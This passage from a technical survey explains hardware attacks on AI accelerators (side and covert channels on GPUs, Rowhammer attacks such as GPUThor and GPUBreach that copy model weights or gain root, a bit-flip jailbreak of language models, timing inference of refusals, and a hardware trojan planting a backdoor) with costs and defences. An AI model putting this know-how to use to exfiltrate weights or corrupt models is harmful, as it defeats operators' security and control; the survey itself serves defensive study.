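Most known protections against physical side channels require changes to the hardware. Designers can mask each number with a random one, or use circuits whose power use varies less. Neither helps owners of existing chips. *No TPU Left Behind* proposes a protection that only requires training the model differently.

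The developer trains several versions of a layer, with different weights but nearly the same effect on accuracy. For each input, the device picks one version at random. An attacker who averages many traces then averages over different weights, which blurs the pattern he is looking for.

To measure the effect, Kurian and colleagues compared the chip's emission for one fixed input with its emission for random inputs. A statistic called the t-score shows how clearly the two differ, and a score above 4.5 conventionally counts as a detectable leak. For V versions of a layer, they derive this upper limit:

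t ≤ K / √(A · (V − 1)/V · d² + B)

K is the strength of the original signal, B is the ordinary noise, A is how strongly differences between the versions add to the noise, and d is the distance between the two most similar versions. Adding versions soon brings little benefit, since (V − 1)/V rises only from 0.5 with two versions to 0.875 with eight. Increasing the differences between versions helps more.

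The team measured these costs on an Edge TPU:

| Network | Protection | Change in accuracy | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | Both layers, 2 to 8 versions | +0.6 to −1.3 points | 3.4 to 5.6 times | 2.3 to 4.3 times |
| Small network for photographs | All layers with weights, 2 versions | −0.5 points | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, a larger image network | First two layers, 3 versions | −0.3 points | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

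The leak became smaller but mostly remained far above the threshold of 4.5. In EfficientNet, the first layer's score fell from 511 to 146. In the digit network, two versions reduced the second layer's score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. With eight very different versions, most of the second layer fell below the threshold, although its peak stayed slightly above, and the first layer still reached 42.

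That last result looks somewhat better than it is, because the team used only 20,000 traces for it, compared with 100,000 for the digit network with two versions. The t-score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so with 100,000 traces, a score of 4.5 would become about 10, and 42 would become about 94. An attacker who collected more traces would find the leak again. But detecting a leak doesn't mean that an attacker could use it to steal the weights.

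The slowdown would be hard to accept in a data centre. An operator with 10,000 fully busy accelerators would need about 32,000 if each request took 3.2 times as long. Much of the delay arises because the Edge TPU cannot choose between alternatives, so it has to process all the versions and discard the results it doesn't need. A GPU could run only the chosen version, but it would still have to store the others, and training would take longer. Training EfficientNet with only two protected layers took 2.7 times as long, and a similar increase would add a large sum to the bill for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

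The defence protects weights but not inputs, as the first layer's scores suggest. The paper on the FPGA attack tested a way to protect inputs by replacing each pixel value with another of a different Hamming weight. The mildest form reduced one victim network's accuracy from 72.4% to 28.5%, while the accuracy of the attacker's network fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. A stronger form reduced the attacker's accuracy further, but training on altered images could recover part of the loss.

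## What one tenant can learn from another through shared hardware

A tenant on a GPU can't build a power sensor, but it can time its own program. The program runs slightly slower when it has to wait for a cache, memory or connection that a neighbour is also using. Leakage through such delays is called a contention channel. It requires no instruments and usually no special privileges, so it suits an attacker who has only rented a machine. It mostly reveals how busy the neighbour is and for how long.

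### How a program times its own memory

Suppose one tenant's program repeatedly reads a small piece of its own memory and times each read. A read takes about 850 nanoseconds when the machine is quiet, but the average rises to 900 when another tenant starts moving a lot of data through the same memory. An attacker can use this delay to tell when the other tenant started and stopped, without seeing the data. Individual read times often vary by more than the delay, so the attacker has to combine many of them.

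Caches allow a more precise attack called Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of a shared cache with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. If some reads are slow, the neighbour has pushed that data out, so the attacker learns which part of the cache the neighbour used. Jin, Guo and Zhang use this method to spy from one virtual machine on another through the small caches in which NVIDIA GPUs keep recent address translations (*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, 2026). Kim, Lim and colleagues exploit time-slicing (*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, 2026).

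A covert channel uses the same delays as these attacks, but its sender and receiver work together, whereas the victim of an attack does not cooperate. The sender keeps the shared hardware busy to signal a 1 and pauses to signal a 0, and the receiver detects the difference by timing its own reads. The sender could be malicious code hidden in a library that the victim installed on a machine that a firewall cuts off from the internet, and it can pass on only the data it already has.

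Covert channels are much easier to build than side channels, because the sender can make the signal as strong as possible and agree on the timing with the receiver in advance. A high data rate over a covert channel is therefore weak evidence of how much an attacker could learn from an unsuspecting tenant.

### Two GPUs and one memory controller

Some clouds rent out the GPUs in a server one at a time, so each customer has a whole chip. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, show that two such customers can still affect each other. Both GPUs exchange data with the host's memory, and this traffic may pass through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes for a group of memory chips. The leak arises in four steps:

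1. The victim's GPU writes to host memory, and the IOMMU translates the addresses.
2. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. If the victim writes to many different pages (fixed-size blocks of memory), the cache runs out of room, and the IOMMU has to look up translations in tables in host memory.
3. These lookups compete with other traffic at the memory controller.
4. The attacker's GPU is reading its own buffer through the same controller, and its reads take longer.

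The delay depends heavily on how many pages the victim touches. Victim writes at 4 gigabytes per second delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds when spread over a large area, but caused no such delay when confined to a small one. The effect disappeared when the team turned off the IOMMU's translation and returned when they turned it back on. They did not observe the lookups directly, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

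The role of the memory controller is more certain. On a server with two processors, a read that normally took 845 nanoseconds took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim was on the attacker's controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when the victim was on the other controller.

Song and colleagues first used the delay as a covert channel. At 20 bits per second, a 512-bit message arrived without errors, and three shorter messages had 1% to 2% of their bits wrong. At 100 bits per second the error rate rose to about 9%, because the receiver had time for only about three measurements per bit.

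### Answer lengths and refusals

The passive attacks target language models that keep some of their data in host memory because the GPU's own memory is too small. Such a model moves data between the two memories throughout each answer, which slows the attacker's reads until the answer is finished. Longer answers therefore cause longer slowdowns. The attacker works out the relation between slowdown time and answer length on one run of the model, then uses it to estimate answer length in a new run without sending the model anything.

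The estimated and true lengths had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely, so the attacker could rank the answers by length almost perfectly. The result held, with some variation, for five models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. However, the researchers had set the length of each answer. When they let the models end their own answers, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. For the simpler task of sorting answers into short, medium and long, the method was no better on most models than a rough measure of how busy the machine was.

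The same timing can reveal a refusal if the model declines forbidden requests in a sentence or two but answers others at length. Song and colleagues measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and for normal answers. Guessing gives 0.5. The results varied greatly between models:

| Victim model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.955 |
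| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No better than guessing in one run; two runs failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No signal |

Mistral gave no signal because it refused only 2 of 22 forbidden requests, and its answers to those requests were as long as its other answers. The best figure comes from the smallest model, on 44 prompts. Even a perfect attack would show only that one of the tenant's users had asked for something the model treats as forbidden, not which user it was or what they had asked for.

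### Why a busy service leaks less

The 0.99 correlation applies only when the attacker can tell where one answer ends and the next begins. The attacker could do this in six of nine new runs of the three larger models. In the other three, the normal read time drifted too much, or the attacker's program split single answers into several pieces.

The attack also needs gaps between requests. It worked when requests were at least about two seconds apart, but at one second or less it could not separate one answer from the next. When the model generated two answers at a time, the attacker's program detected only two periods of activity across sixty requests. A commercial service that handles dozens of requests in a batch would be much harder to spy on this way.

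The leak also requires steady writing to host memory. In a test with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no leak below an average of about 2 gigabytes per second. One victim that did leak, a model run with a program called SGLang, produced only 3.06 tokens per second. Few providers would accept that speed. A service that keeps its weights in accelerator memory also avoids most of this traffic.

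The team also tried to make a realistic service leak information. They ran a model of 7 billion weights with vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and LMCache, which moves KV caches to host memory. Even with 48 requests at once and traffic peaking at 8.47 gigabytes per second, the attacker could not tell whether the model was working or idle. This is probably because LMCache writes in short bursts with pauses between them, which keeps the average traffic low. But this test used a different server from the SGLang test, so the hardware may explain part of the difference.

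The attacks on answers fail if the host's memory is otherwise idle, although the attacker can create the memory load they need. The researchers showed the underlying leak between processes, containers and user accounts, but did not test it between virtual machines, which many clouds use to separate customers.

### Two ways to stop it

The first defence is to put customers who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers. The test on the two-processor server showed that this removes almost the entire signal, but it limits which customers an operator can place together. If a server had two controllers and eight customers with one GPU each, some customers would have to share a controller.

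The second defence adds dummy writes to hide how many pages the victim touches, so that a small task looks like a large one. Song and colleagues tested this with two artificial workloads. With 256 mebibytes of padding, the attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.47, even after the attacker retrained on the padded traffic. The dummy writes constantly use memory bandwidth, and the team has not measured how much they would slow a real service. To hide the length of an answer, the dummy writes would presumably also have to continue after the answer had ended.

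### GPUs joined by NVLink

Contention is easier to measure on the direct links between GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a covert channel over NVIDIA's NVLink that carried 70.59 kilobits per second, about 3,500 times the rate of the memory-controller channel, with about 4.8% of the bits wrong. The receiver repeatedly copies 256 bytes from one GPU to another and times each copy. The sender signals a 1 by making a copy over the same link at the same time.

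Both programs ran in one virtual machine, on V100 GPUs that the team rented from Google Cloud. The channel therefore applies to people who share a virtual machine, such as colleagues or the clients of a company that resells GPU time.

A tenant can also use the same delays passively, to identify what another tenant is running. Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise which of 18 programs another user was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training. On Google's machines, timing alone gave an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, of about 97% when the victim used two GPUs, but only 73% when it used eight. The networks were small by current standards, and recognising one from a known list is far easier than recovering the design of an unknown one.

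*NVBleed* also reports leakage between virtual machines on Google Cloud. The team rented one machine with four GPUs and split it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each, so the attack did not involve two Google customers. The spy could not cause contention between the virtual machines, so it read the GPUs' built-in performance counters, which record traffic on their links. The counters showed traces of the other virtual machine's activity even though the link between the two was unused. From these traces, the spy recognised which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of almost 89%.

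A 2019 driver update lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. A customer who controls a whole virtual machine can get around this by installing an older driver. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether Google ever places two customers on GPUs linked in this way, and left newer versions of NVLink for later work.

### Partitions of one GPU

MIG, NVIDIA's way of dividing a GPU into partitions, should prevent this kind of contention. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found an exception on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. It involves memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier memory operations before starting later ones. A barrier in one partition delays certain reads in the others by about 0.7% on average.

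Programs seldom use barriers directly, but on this GPU every kernel launch triggers them. Language models launch kernels constantly. GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion weights, launched about 19,000 in one test run. A spy in another partition can therefore track the timing of the launches, which differs between models and changes when a model goes from processing the prompt to generating output.

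Gu and colleagues used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models a neighbouring tenant was running, with an F1 score of 94%. They also inferred the length of GPT-Neo's output from how long it spent generating text. For outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact token count 97.4% of the time. As a covert channel, the barriers carried up to 1.57 kilobits per second after allowing for errors.

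This attack is stronger evidence about data-centre hardware than most of those described so far, but the evidence comes from small models under light load. The token count is exact only when the model handles one request at a time. With larger batches, the spy can see when answers end but cannot match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that people mostly use MIG for lightly loaded services, which often handle one request at a time.

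The results also depend on the chip generation. The attack also worked on the H200. On the older A100 and A30, the covert channel worked, but the spying did not because launching a kernel on those chips does not trigger a barrier. NVIDIA told the researchers that Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better and weaken the signal, which would make the attack matter less on the newest chips, but *Behind Bars* did not test any Blackwell GPUs.

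A victim could hide its timing pattern by renting a second partition and issuing random barriers from it, at extra cost. Developers could also combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which takes a lot of work. Neither measure would necessarily stop other attacks on MIG. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on breaking GPU isolation, cites one called *Migraine* that uses contention over page faults, which are interruptions that occur when a program needs data not yet in memory.

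### Matrix units inside CPUs

Recent Intel server CPUs have a matrix unit, called AMX, which can run smaller models without a GPU. When the unit is idle, the chip switches it off in stages to save power. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that one multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. An attacker on the same CPU core can time its own multiplication, and a fast result means another program has used the unit recently.

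The two programs take turns, and the attacker measures what the victim has left behind, so this is not contention in the strict sense. Kalyanapu and colleagues used this method for membership inference, finding out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They attacked a network that stops early when it is confident of its answer. Networks tend to be more confident about texts they were trained on, so an early stop suggests that the text was in the training data. The attacker was right 81% of the time without seeing the model's output.

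The researchers also attacked a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its subnetworks, called experts. They could always tell which of two experts the model had used if one had at least eight more layers than the other. With a difference of two layers, their success rate was 46%, no better than guessing. Experts are usually the same size, so the attack would probably reveal little about most mixture-of-experts models. Both models attacked were small networks built for the experiments.

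An operator can block the local attack by never letting two customers use the same core. In a remote version, the attacker does not need to run a program on the victim's machine, but the victim's code must contain a Spectre-type weakness. Over a busy network, this version read one bit of memory every 15 seconds. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key would take just over an hour.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released firmware to counter the most serious variants. A complete fix has a high overhead. Keeping the unit powered on all the time raised power use by up to 12%, and keeping it in its deepest sleep state between uses slowed the work by 35%.

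### How long it would take to move a model

The covert rates give a limit on how much data an attacker could move. The table applies them to the same key, prompt and model as the earlier table of leakage rates, and rounds NVBleed's rate to 70 kilobits per second.

| Covert channel | Rate | 256-bit key | 1,000-token prompt | 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory controller (Song and colleagues) | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 14 minutes | 890 years |
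| MIG partitions (Gu and colleagues) | 1.57 kbit/s | 0.16 seconds | 11 seconds | 11 years |
| NVLink (Zhang and colleagues) | 70 kbit/s | 4 milliseconds | 0.24 seconds | 93 days |

The last figure is somewhat optimistic for the attacker. About one bit in 21 arrives wrong, so the sender would have to add bits for error correction. If the errors are simple flips, even a perfect code would leave only about 51 kilobits per second. The transfer would then take about four months, long enough for the stolen weights in the earlier example to lose all their value.

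An attacker could speed this up by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which halves the data, and by splitting the transfer across several machines. Ten NVLink channels, one per machine, could move the model in about five days at the full rate, not counting error correction. But on each machine, the attacker would need a sender with access to the weights and a receiver on a linked GPU.

In every case the sender must already have the weights, so the theft has largely succeeded before the transfer begins. The passive attacks don't help an attacker obtain the weights. They reveal when a model is running, which model it is and how much output it produces, but none of them recovered any of the weights. Longer observation would give an attacker more of the same information about the model's users.

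Small secrets, however, can leak quickly. Malicious code that can read a 256-bit key but has no network connection could send it to a neighbouring tenant in 13 seconds, even over the slowest channel in the table. If the key encrypts the model's weights, an attacker could use it to decrypt a stolen copy.

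## Changing what an accelerator stores or computes

Attackers have not recovered the weights of a large model by only timing or measuring a chip, but they have come closer by deliberately causing errors. On some GPUs, a program that flips one well-placed bit can then read and rewrite everything in the GPU's memory, including another program's weights. Researchers have so far shown this only on cards with GDDR6 memory, not on the chips with HBM that serve the largest models.

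### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in long rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip renews every row many times a second. To read from a row, the chip has to activate all of it, which slightly disturbs the cells in the rows beside it. This is usually harmless, but if a program activates one row many thousands of times before the chip next renews the neighbouring rows, a few weak cells in those rows can change from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The checks that keep programs out of each other's memory do not prevent this, because the program never accesses the neighbouring rows.

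Memory makers responded with a defence inside the chip, Target Row Refresh, which looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers activate many decoy rows to fill its list, but this leaves them less time to activate the row next to their target.

Researchers have flipped bits in CPU memory this way since 2014, but GPUs looked like harder targets. Reading GPU memory takes up to four times as long, the memory refreshes its rows more often, and NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses share a row. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) overcame these problems on an RTX A6000, partly by having many threads read at once. They tested four of the card's 384 banks (groups of memory rows), about 1% of its memory, and produced eight bit flips.

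### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Eight flips in several hundred megabytes may sound harmless, but a network's weights are often floating-point numbers, and some of their bits matter far more than others. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, its value is:

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

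A weight of 0.5 has a sign and fraction of 0 and an exponent field of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2¹⁵.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If one weight is 32,768 and the others are smaller than 1, its term dominates the sum, and all later layers compute from the wrong result.

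Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested this on five image-recognition networks. A single bit flip cut the networks' accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, leaving them able to recognise almost none of the test pictures. AlexNet, the least accurate of the five, normally recognises only about 57%.

The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. Developers publish many language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In a common 8-bit floating-point format with four exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 128. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so one flip can change a weight by at most about half the format's range. A service that uses 8-bit weights is therefore less sensitive to a single flip, but not immune.

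Only one bit in 16 has this drastic effect, so the attacker still needs some luck or control to get the victim's weights placed on a suitable weak cell. *GPUHammer* also assumes that the attacker and victim share a GPU and have data in the same memory bank.

Subtler sabotage requires flipping particular bits. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) jailbreaks language models, making them answer requests they would normally refuse, by flipping up to 25 chosen bits. An attacker with eight weak cells in four memory banks has little hope of hitting 25 chosen bits.

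### NVIDIA's first answer and its cost

In a July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA said that the Toronto team had attacked a card with error correction (ECC) off, and that turning it on solved the problem. This was reasonable advice at the time, because ECC on these cards can repair any single wrong bit in a small block of data, and *GPUHammer* never produced more than one flip in the same row.

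On GPUs with GDDR memory, ECC slows some work by up to 10%. It also stores two extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data, which takes up about 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. An owner who did not share the card with strangers could also argue that they did not need this protection, because the only known attack damaged another user's data on the same card.

### From damaged weights to control of the host

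Three attacks in early April 2026 undermined that argument. Each of them aimed at the GPU's page tables instead of the weights.

A page-table entry contains the number of a page in physical memory. If one bit of this number flips, the program's next access goes to a different page. The attacker arranges the memory so that this other page also holds page-table entries. The program can then edit those entries as if they were its own data and point its addresses anywhere in physical memory. After that, the attacker no longer needs Rowhammer. Changing 25 particular bits of a model is no longer difficult either, because the program can write the new values directly.

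Researchers at the University of North Carolina, Georgia Tech and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI developed GDDRHammer, and a separate group that included researchers from Purdue and the University of Rochester developed GeForge. According to *GDDRHammer et GeForge*, a French account of both, the GDDRHammer team examined 25 GDDR6 cards and produced on average 64 times as many bit flips as earlier work. The GeForge team found 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an A6000.

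Both attacks also read and wrote the host's memory. A page-table entry records whether a page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so an attacker who can edit entries can make the GPU access the host's memory. The IOMMU is meant to block this, but Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that the usual BIOS settings leave it off.

GPUBreach, the Toronto group's second attack, worked even with the IOMMU on. An IOMMU must leave some memory open to the GPU so that the GPU and its driver can communicate, and the driver treated the data there as valid. Lin and colleagues corrupted that data to make the driver write outside its proper memory, which gave them root, the highest level of access to the operating system. Root access makes the attack useful even to someone who has the whole GPU to themselves.

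Three results on the GPU itself bear more directly on AI services:

- The attacker could read another program's secret keys while it used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.
- By changing one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the library that performs matrix multiplications, the attacker reduced the accuracy of image networks from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so an owner who checked them would find nothing wrong.
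- The attacker could copy a language model's weights out of GPU memory.

With the last of these, a model's size no longer protects it much, because a program that can read all of a GPU's memory only has to copy the data and send it away. GPUBreach is the only attack described here that takes a language model's weights from a GPU without a cooperating program on the victim's side. The A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, so it could not hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, let alone a frontier model. The models at risk are the smaller ones that companies run on rented workstation cards.

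The cloud companies' reaction is hard to interpret. The team informed NVIDIA in November 2025, and later Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a bounty of $600, a small sum for an attack that gives the attacker control of a machine. Perhaps Google saw little danger to its own cloud.

### Why a code that corrects one error can fail on three

None of these attacks worked with ECC on, because they produced too few flips to put two in the same small block of data. ECC on these cards uses a code that corrects one error and detects two. Such codes work by keeping valid patterns far apart. The simplest example stores a bit as four copies, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid. Suppose the memory stores 0000:

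- **One flip** gives 0001. This is one step from 0000 and three from 1111, so the decoder restores 0000.
- **Two flips** give 0011, which is equally far from both. The decoder can't tell which is right and reports an error.
- **Three flips** give 0111, which is one step from 1111. The decoder changes it to 1111 and reports that it has corrected a single error.

Real codes use far fewer extra bits, but any two of their valid patterns also differ in at least four places. Three flips can therefore leave the data one bit away from a wrong valid pattern, and the decoder then flips that bit and produces the wrong pattern. Some triple errors in a real code match no single-bit error, so the decoder detects them instead.

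NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from errors they induced that every 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits. When three bits flipped in such a block on their A6000, the card counted a corrected error, flipped a fourth bit and kept running, as in the example.

A code that corrects every single-bit error and detects every double-bit error in 128 data bits needs at least nine check bits, but one byte has only eight. The inferred layout may therefore be slightly wrong, or the protection may be slightly weaker than described.

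### How GPUThor got past ECC

GPUThor flipped many more bits than *GPUHammer* by activating rows more often. On the four cards tested, a neighbouring row had to be activated at least 12,300 to 15,800 times within one refresh period before a bit flipped. *GPUHammer*'s method managed roughly 16,700 activations, barely enough to flip the weakest cells. It spent as much time on each decoy row as on the row next to the target. Lin and colleagues worked out how the GPU merges repeated reads and how often Target Row Refresh acts, and raised the number of activations to about 110,000.

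On the A6000, the number of bit flips per gigabyte rose from *GPUHammer*'s 16 to about 114,000. On the A5000, it was about 378,000. Blacksmith, one of the strongest attacks on CPU memory, reached about 550,000.

More flips mean disproportionately more double flips. If n flips fall at random among N blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about:

n² / (2N)

So doubling the flips quadruples the pairs. An A6000 bank contains about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes, and a bank on the other three cards about 4.2 million. The table compares this formula with what Lin and colleagues found in four banks of each card, with ECC off:

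| Card | Flips per bank | Double flips per bank, by chance | Double flips per bank, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 12 | 13 |
| RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 66 | 77 |
| RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

If the flips were scattered at random, about 335 double flips would be expected across all 16 banks, and the team found 387. The number of flips is therefore enough to explain why ECC failed. With *GPUHammer*'s two flips per bank, the chance of even one double flip on the A6000 would have been less than one in 10,000. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips per bank, which makes the expected number of double flips about 50 million times as high.

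Triple flips are much rarer. The team found two, both on the A5000.

### What an attacker gains with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test real ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud that kept ECC off and did not let customers turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC could detect but not correct, and one triple error that it wrongly corrected.

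An outage is the easiest effect to achieve. An uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, as the team assumes from a study of GPU failures, the machine is out of service about 23% of the time. The GPU also replaces each faulty row with a spare, but it has only eight spares per bank. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 had used all the spares in one bank and marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card.

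The more serious result is root access to the host, which the team reached in two ways.

The triple error was more convenient for the attacker because ECC treated it as repaired and the program kept running. The attacker could then continue as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU enabled.

Double errors are more common but leave the attacker little time. After detecting one, the GPU lets running programs continue for up to 10 milliseconds, and they can still use the corrupted data. The attack on the host took less than one millisecond, but this version works only if the IOMMU is off and the attacker already knows where the operating system keeps certain data. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in places where they would have been useful to an attacker.

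With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the takeover depends on a single triple flip observed on one card. By chance alone, the four banks should have contained about 0.03 triple flips. Either the team was lucky or weak cells occur in clusters, and one observation is not enough to tell which. If one in four banks has a triple flip, the whole card has about 96, and an attacker is almost sure to find one.

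ECC still makes the attack much slower. With ECC off and no prior preparation, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes to gain control of the A6000's memory, compared with almost 22 hours for *GPUHammer*'s method. With ECC on, finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. Lin and colleagues assumed that nobody else was using the card, which makes the position of data in its memory predictable. Other users' activity would probably make the attack harder.

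Some press reports made claims that the paper does not support. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* makes two such claims: that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, and that the 387 double flips occurred despite ECC.

### Can owners fix it?

The team informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August. According to The Next Web, the notice advises owners to turn on ECC and the IOMMU together, watch the GPU's error reports, and restrict programs they don't trust. This advice addresses the double-error attack, which fails when the IOMMU is on, but not the triple-error attack.

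Monitoring error reports could help detect these attacks. An attacker looking for double and triple bit flips also causes many single ones, and ECC counts each one it corrects. Four days of steadily rising counts should attract attention. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops. Someone also has to check it, and when a customer rents a whole machine, the only person who can see the counter may be that customer, who may also be the attacker.

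No software update can remove the weakness, because it lies in the memory chips. Future GPUs could use stronger error-correcting codes, or memory that counts each row's activations and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Stronger codes need more check bits and more bandwidth, and researchers have yet to measure the overhead of the other defences on a GPU. Memory encryption, which belongs with confidential computing, is another possibility.

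Attackers can already get some of the software they need. The Toronto group published GPUBreach's code and reused it for GPUThor. It planned to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where it was to present the paper. No later report seems to confirm the release.

There also seem to be no reports of criminals using Rowhammer on GPUs. Sims found no reported use of Rowhammer outside research when he wrote about GDDRHammer in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. This is weak reassurance, since an operator might easily mistake an attack for faulty memory.

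### Which cloud chips are exposed

Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on several other cards, and got no flips on any of them:

| Memory | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 for laptops, newer workstation cards | No flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2 | A30 | No flips |

The A10 and L4 matter because clouds rent them out for running models. The L4 is also the card that Amazon divides into slices, so co-tenants there would have had the best opportunity to use this attack. The A10 uses the same processor design as the A6000 but showed no bit flips, which suggests that the type of GPU matters less than the memory chips and their defences. However, the tests covered only 1 gigabyte per card and used patterns the team had developed for other cards.

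The paper does not mention testing any GPU with GDDR7, the memory in the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards that Google rents out, but The Next Web reports that the researchers found no bit flips in GDDR7 either.

HBM is the most important case because the large data-centre GPUs use it. There still seems to be no published Rowhammer attack on such a GPU. NVIDIA says the GPUThor patterns produced no bit flips on cards with HBM2e.

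Still, there's no physical reason to think HBM is immune. Researchers who controlled HBM2 chips directly, without a GPU in between, flipped bits after about 20,000 row activations, not many more than the GDDR6 cards needed. Nobody has shown that a program on a GPU can activate rows often enough to do the same and get past the memory's defences. NVIDIA's 2025 notice also covered the Hopper and Blackwell generations, whose largest chips use HBM.

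Reports about the A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, confuse whether its ECC would miss a triple bit flip with whether an attacker can cause one. Lin and colleagues argue that the A100 uses the same kind of ECC, so a triple flip would get past it too. They are probably right, but they showed no flips on an A100. Newer HBM3 chips add another error-correcting code inside the memory itself, though Rowhammer attacks have succeeded against this kind of protection on CPU memory.

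For workstation cards, the evidence comes from real clouds. Two providers rented out such cards with ECC off. The GPUThor team flipped bits on three models of rented card in a commercial cloud, though only inside virtual machines it controlled. Gaining control of the GPU's memory on those cards took about a minute. Amazon and Google also let customers turn ECC off on the GPUs they rent.

The fourth premise is therefore well supported for this class of hardware. A company that runs a private model on a rented A5000 could lose the whole model if strangers can also run programs on the same machine. The same can happen on a single-tenant machine if a library or other downloaded code is malicious.

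### Voltage faults on shared FPGAs

Rowhammer changes stored data, while a voltage fault corrupts a calculation in progress and leaves the stored data intact. A circuit must finish a multiplication before the clock signal triggers the next circuit to read the result. A drop in supply voltage slows the circuit, and if the drop is deep enough, the next circuit reads an unfinished, wrong result.

When two customers share an FPGA, one can disrupt the other's computation without touching the machine. The attacker loads a circuit that suddenly draws a large current, which lowers the voltage across the whole chip. In *DeepStrike* (2021), Luo, Gongye and colleagues used such a circuit to make a victim's neural network misclassify its inputs. They used a sensor like the one in the colour-picture attack to detect when the network reached a particular layer, and timed the voltage drop to match.

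Timing matters because some layers tolerate errors better than others. Depending on where it occurs, a wrong product may disappear in a later sum or change the final answer. Once the voltage recovers, the network works normally again, with no trace of the attack in its weights or software. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep disturbing the chip.

*DeepStrike* is now mainly of historical interest for cloud AI, because Amazon doesn't share its cloud FPGAs between customers, and customers can't load circuits onto a GPU or TPU. There seems to be no public report of such an attack on a commercial AI service.

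### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is in the chip from the start. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built one into the design of a commercial Xilinx accelerator that runs on FPGAs. The accelerator has to load weights from memory before it can use them, and when the trojan detects one particular model, it replaces a few of the weights on their way to the arithmetic units.

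The target was a network that recognises traffic signs. Replacing 30 of its weights (0.069%) was enough to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in the picture. The network otherwise behaved almost as before. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by only 0.24% and did not slow it down.

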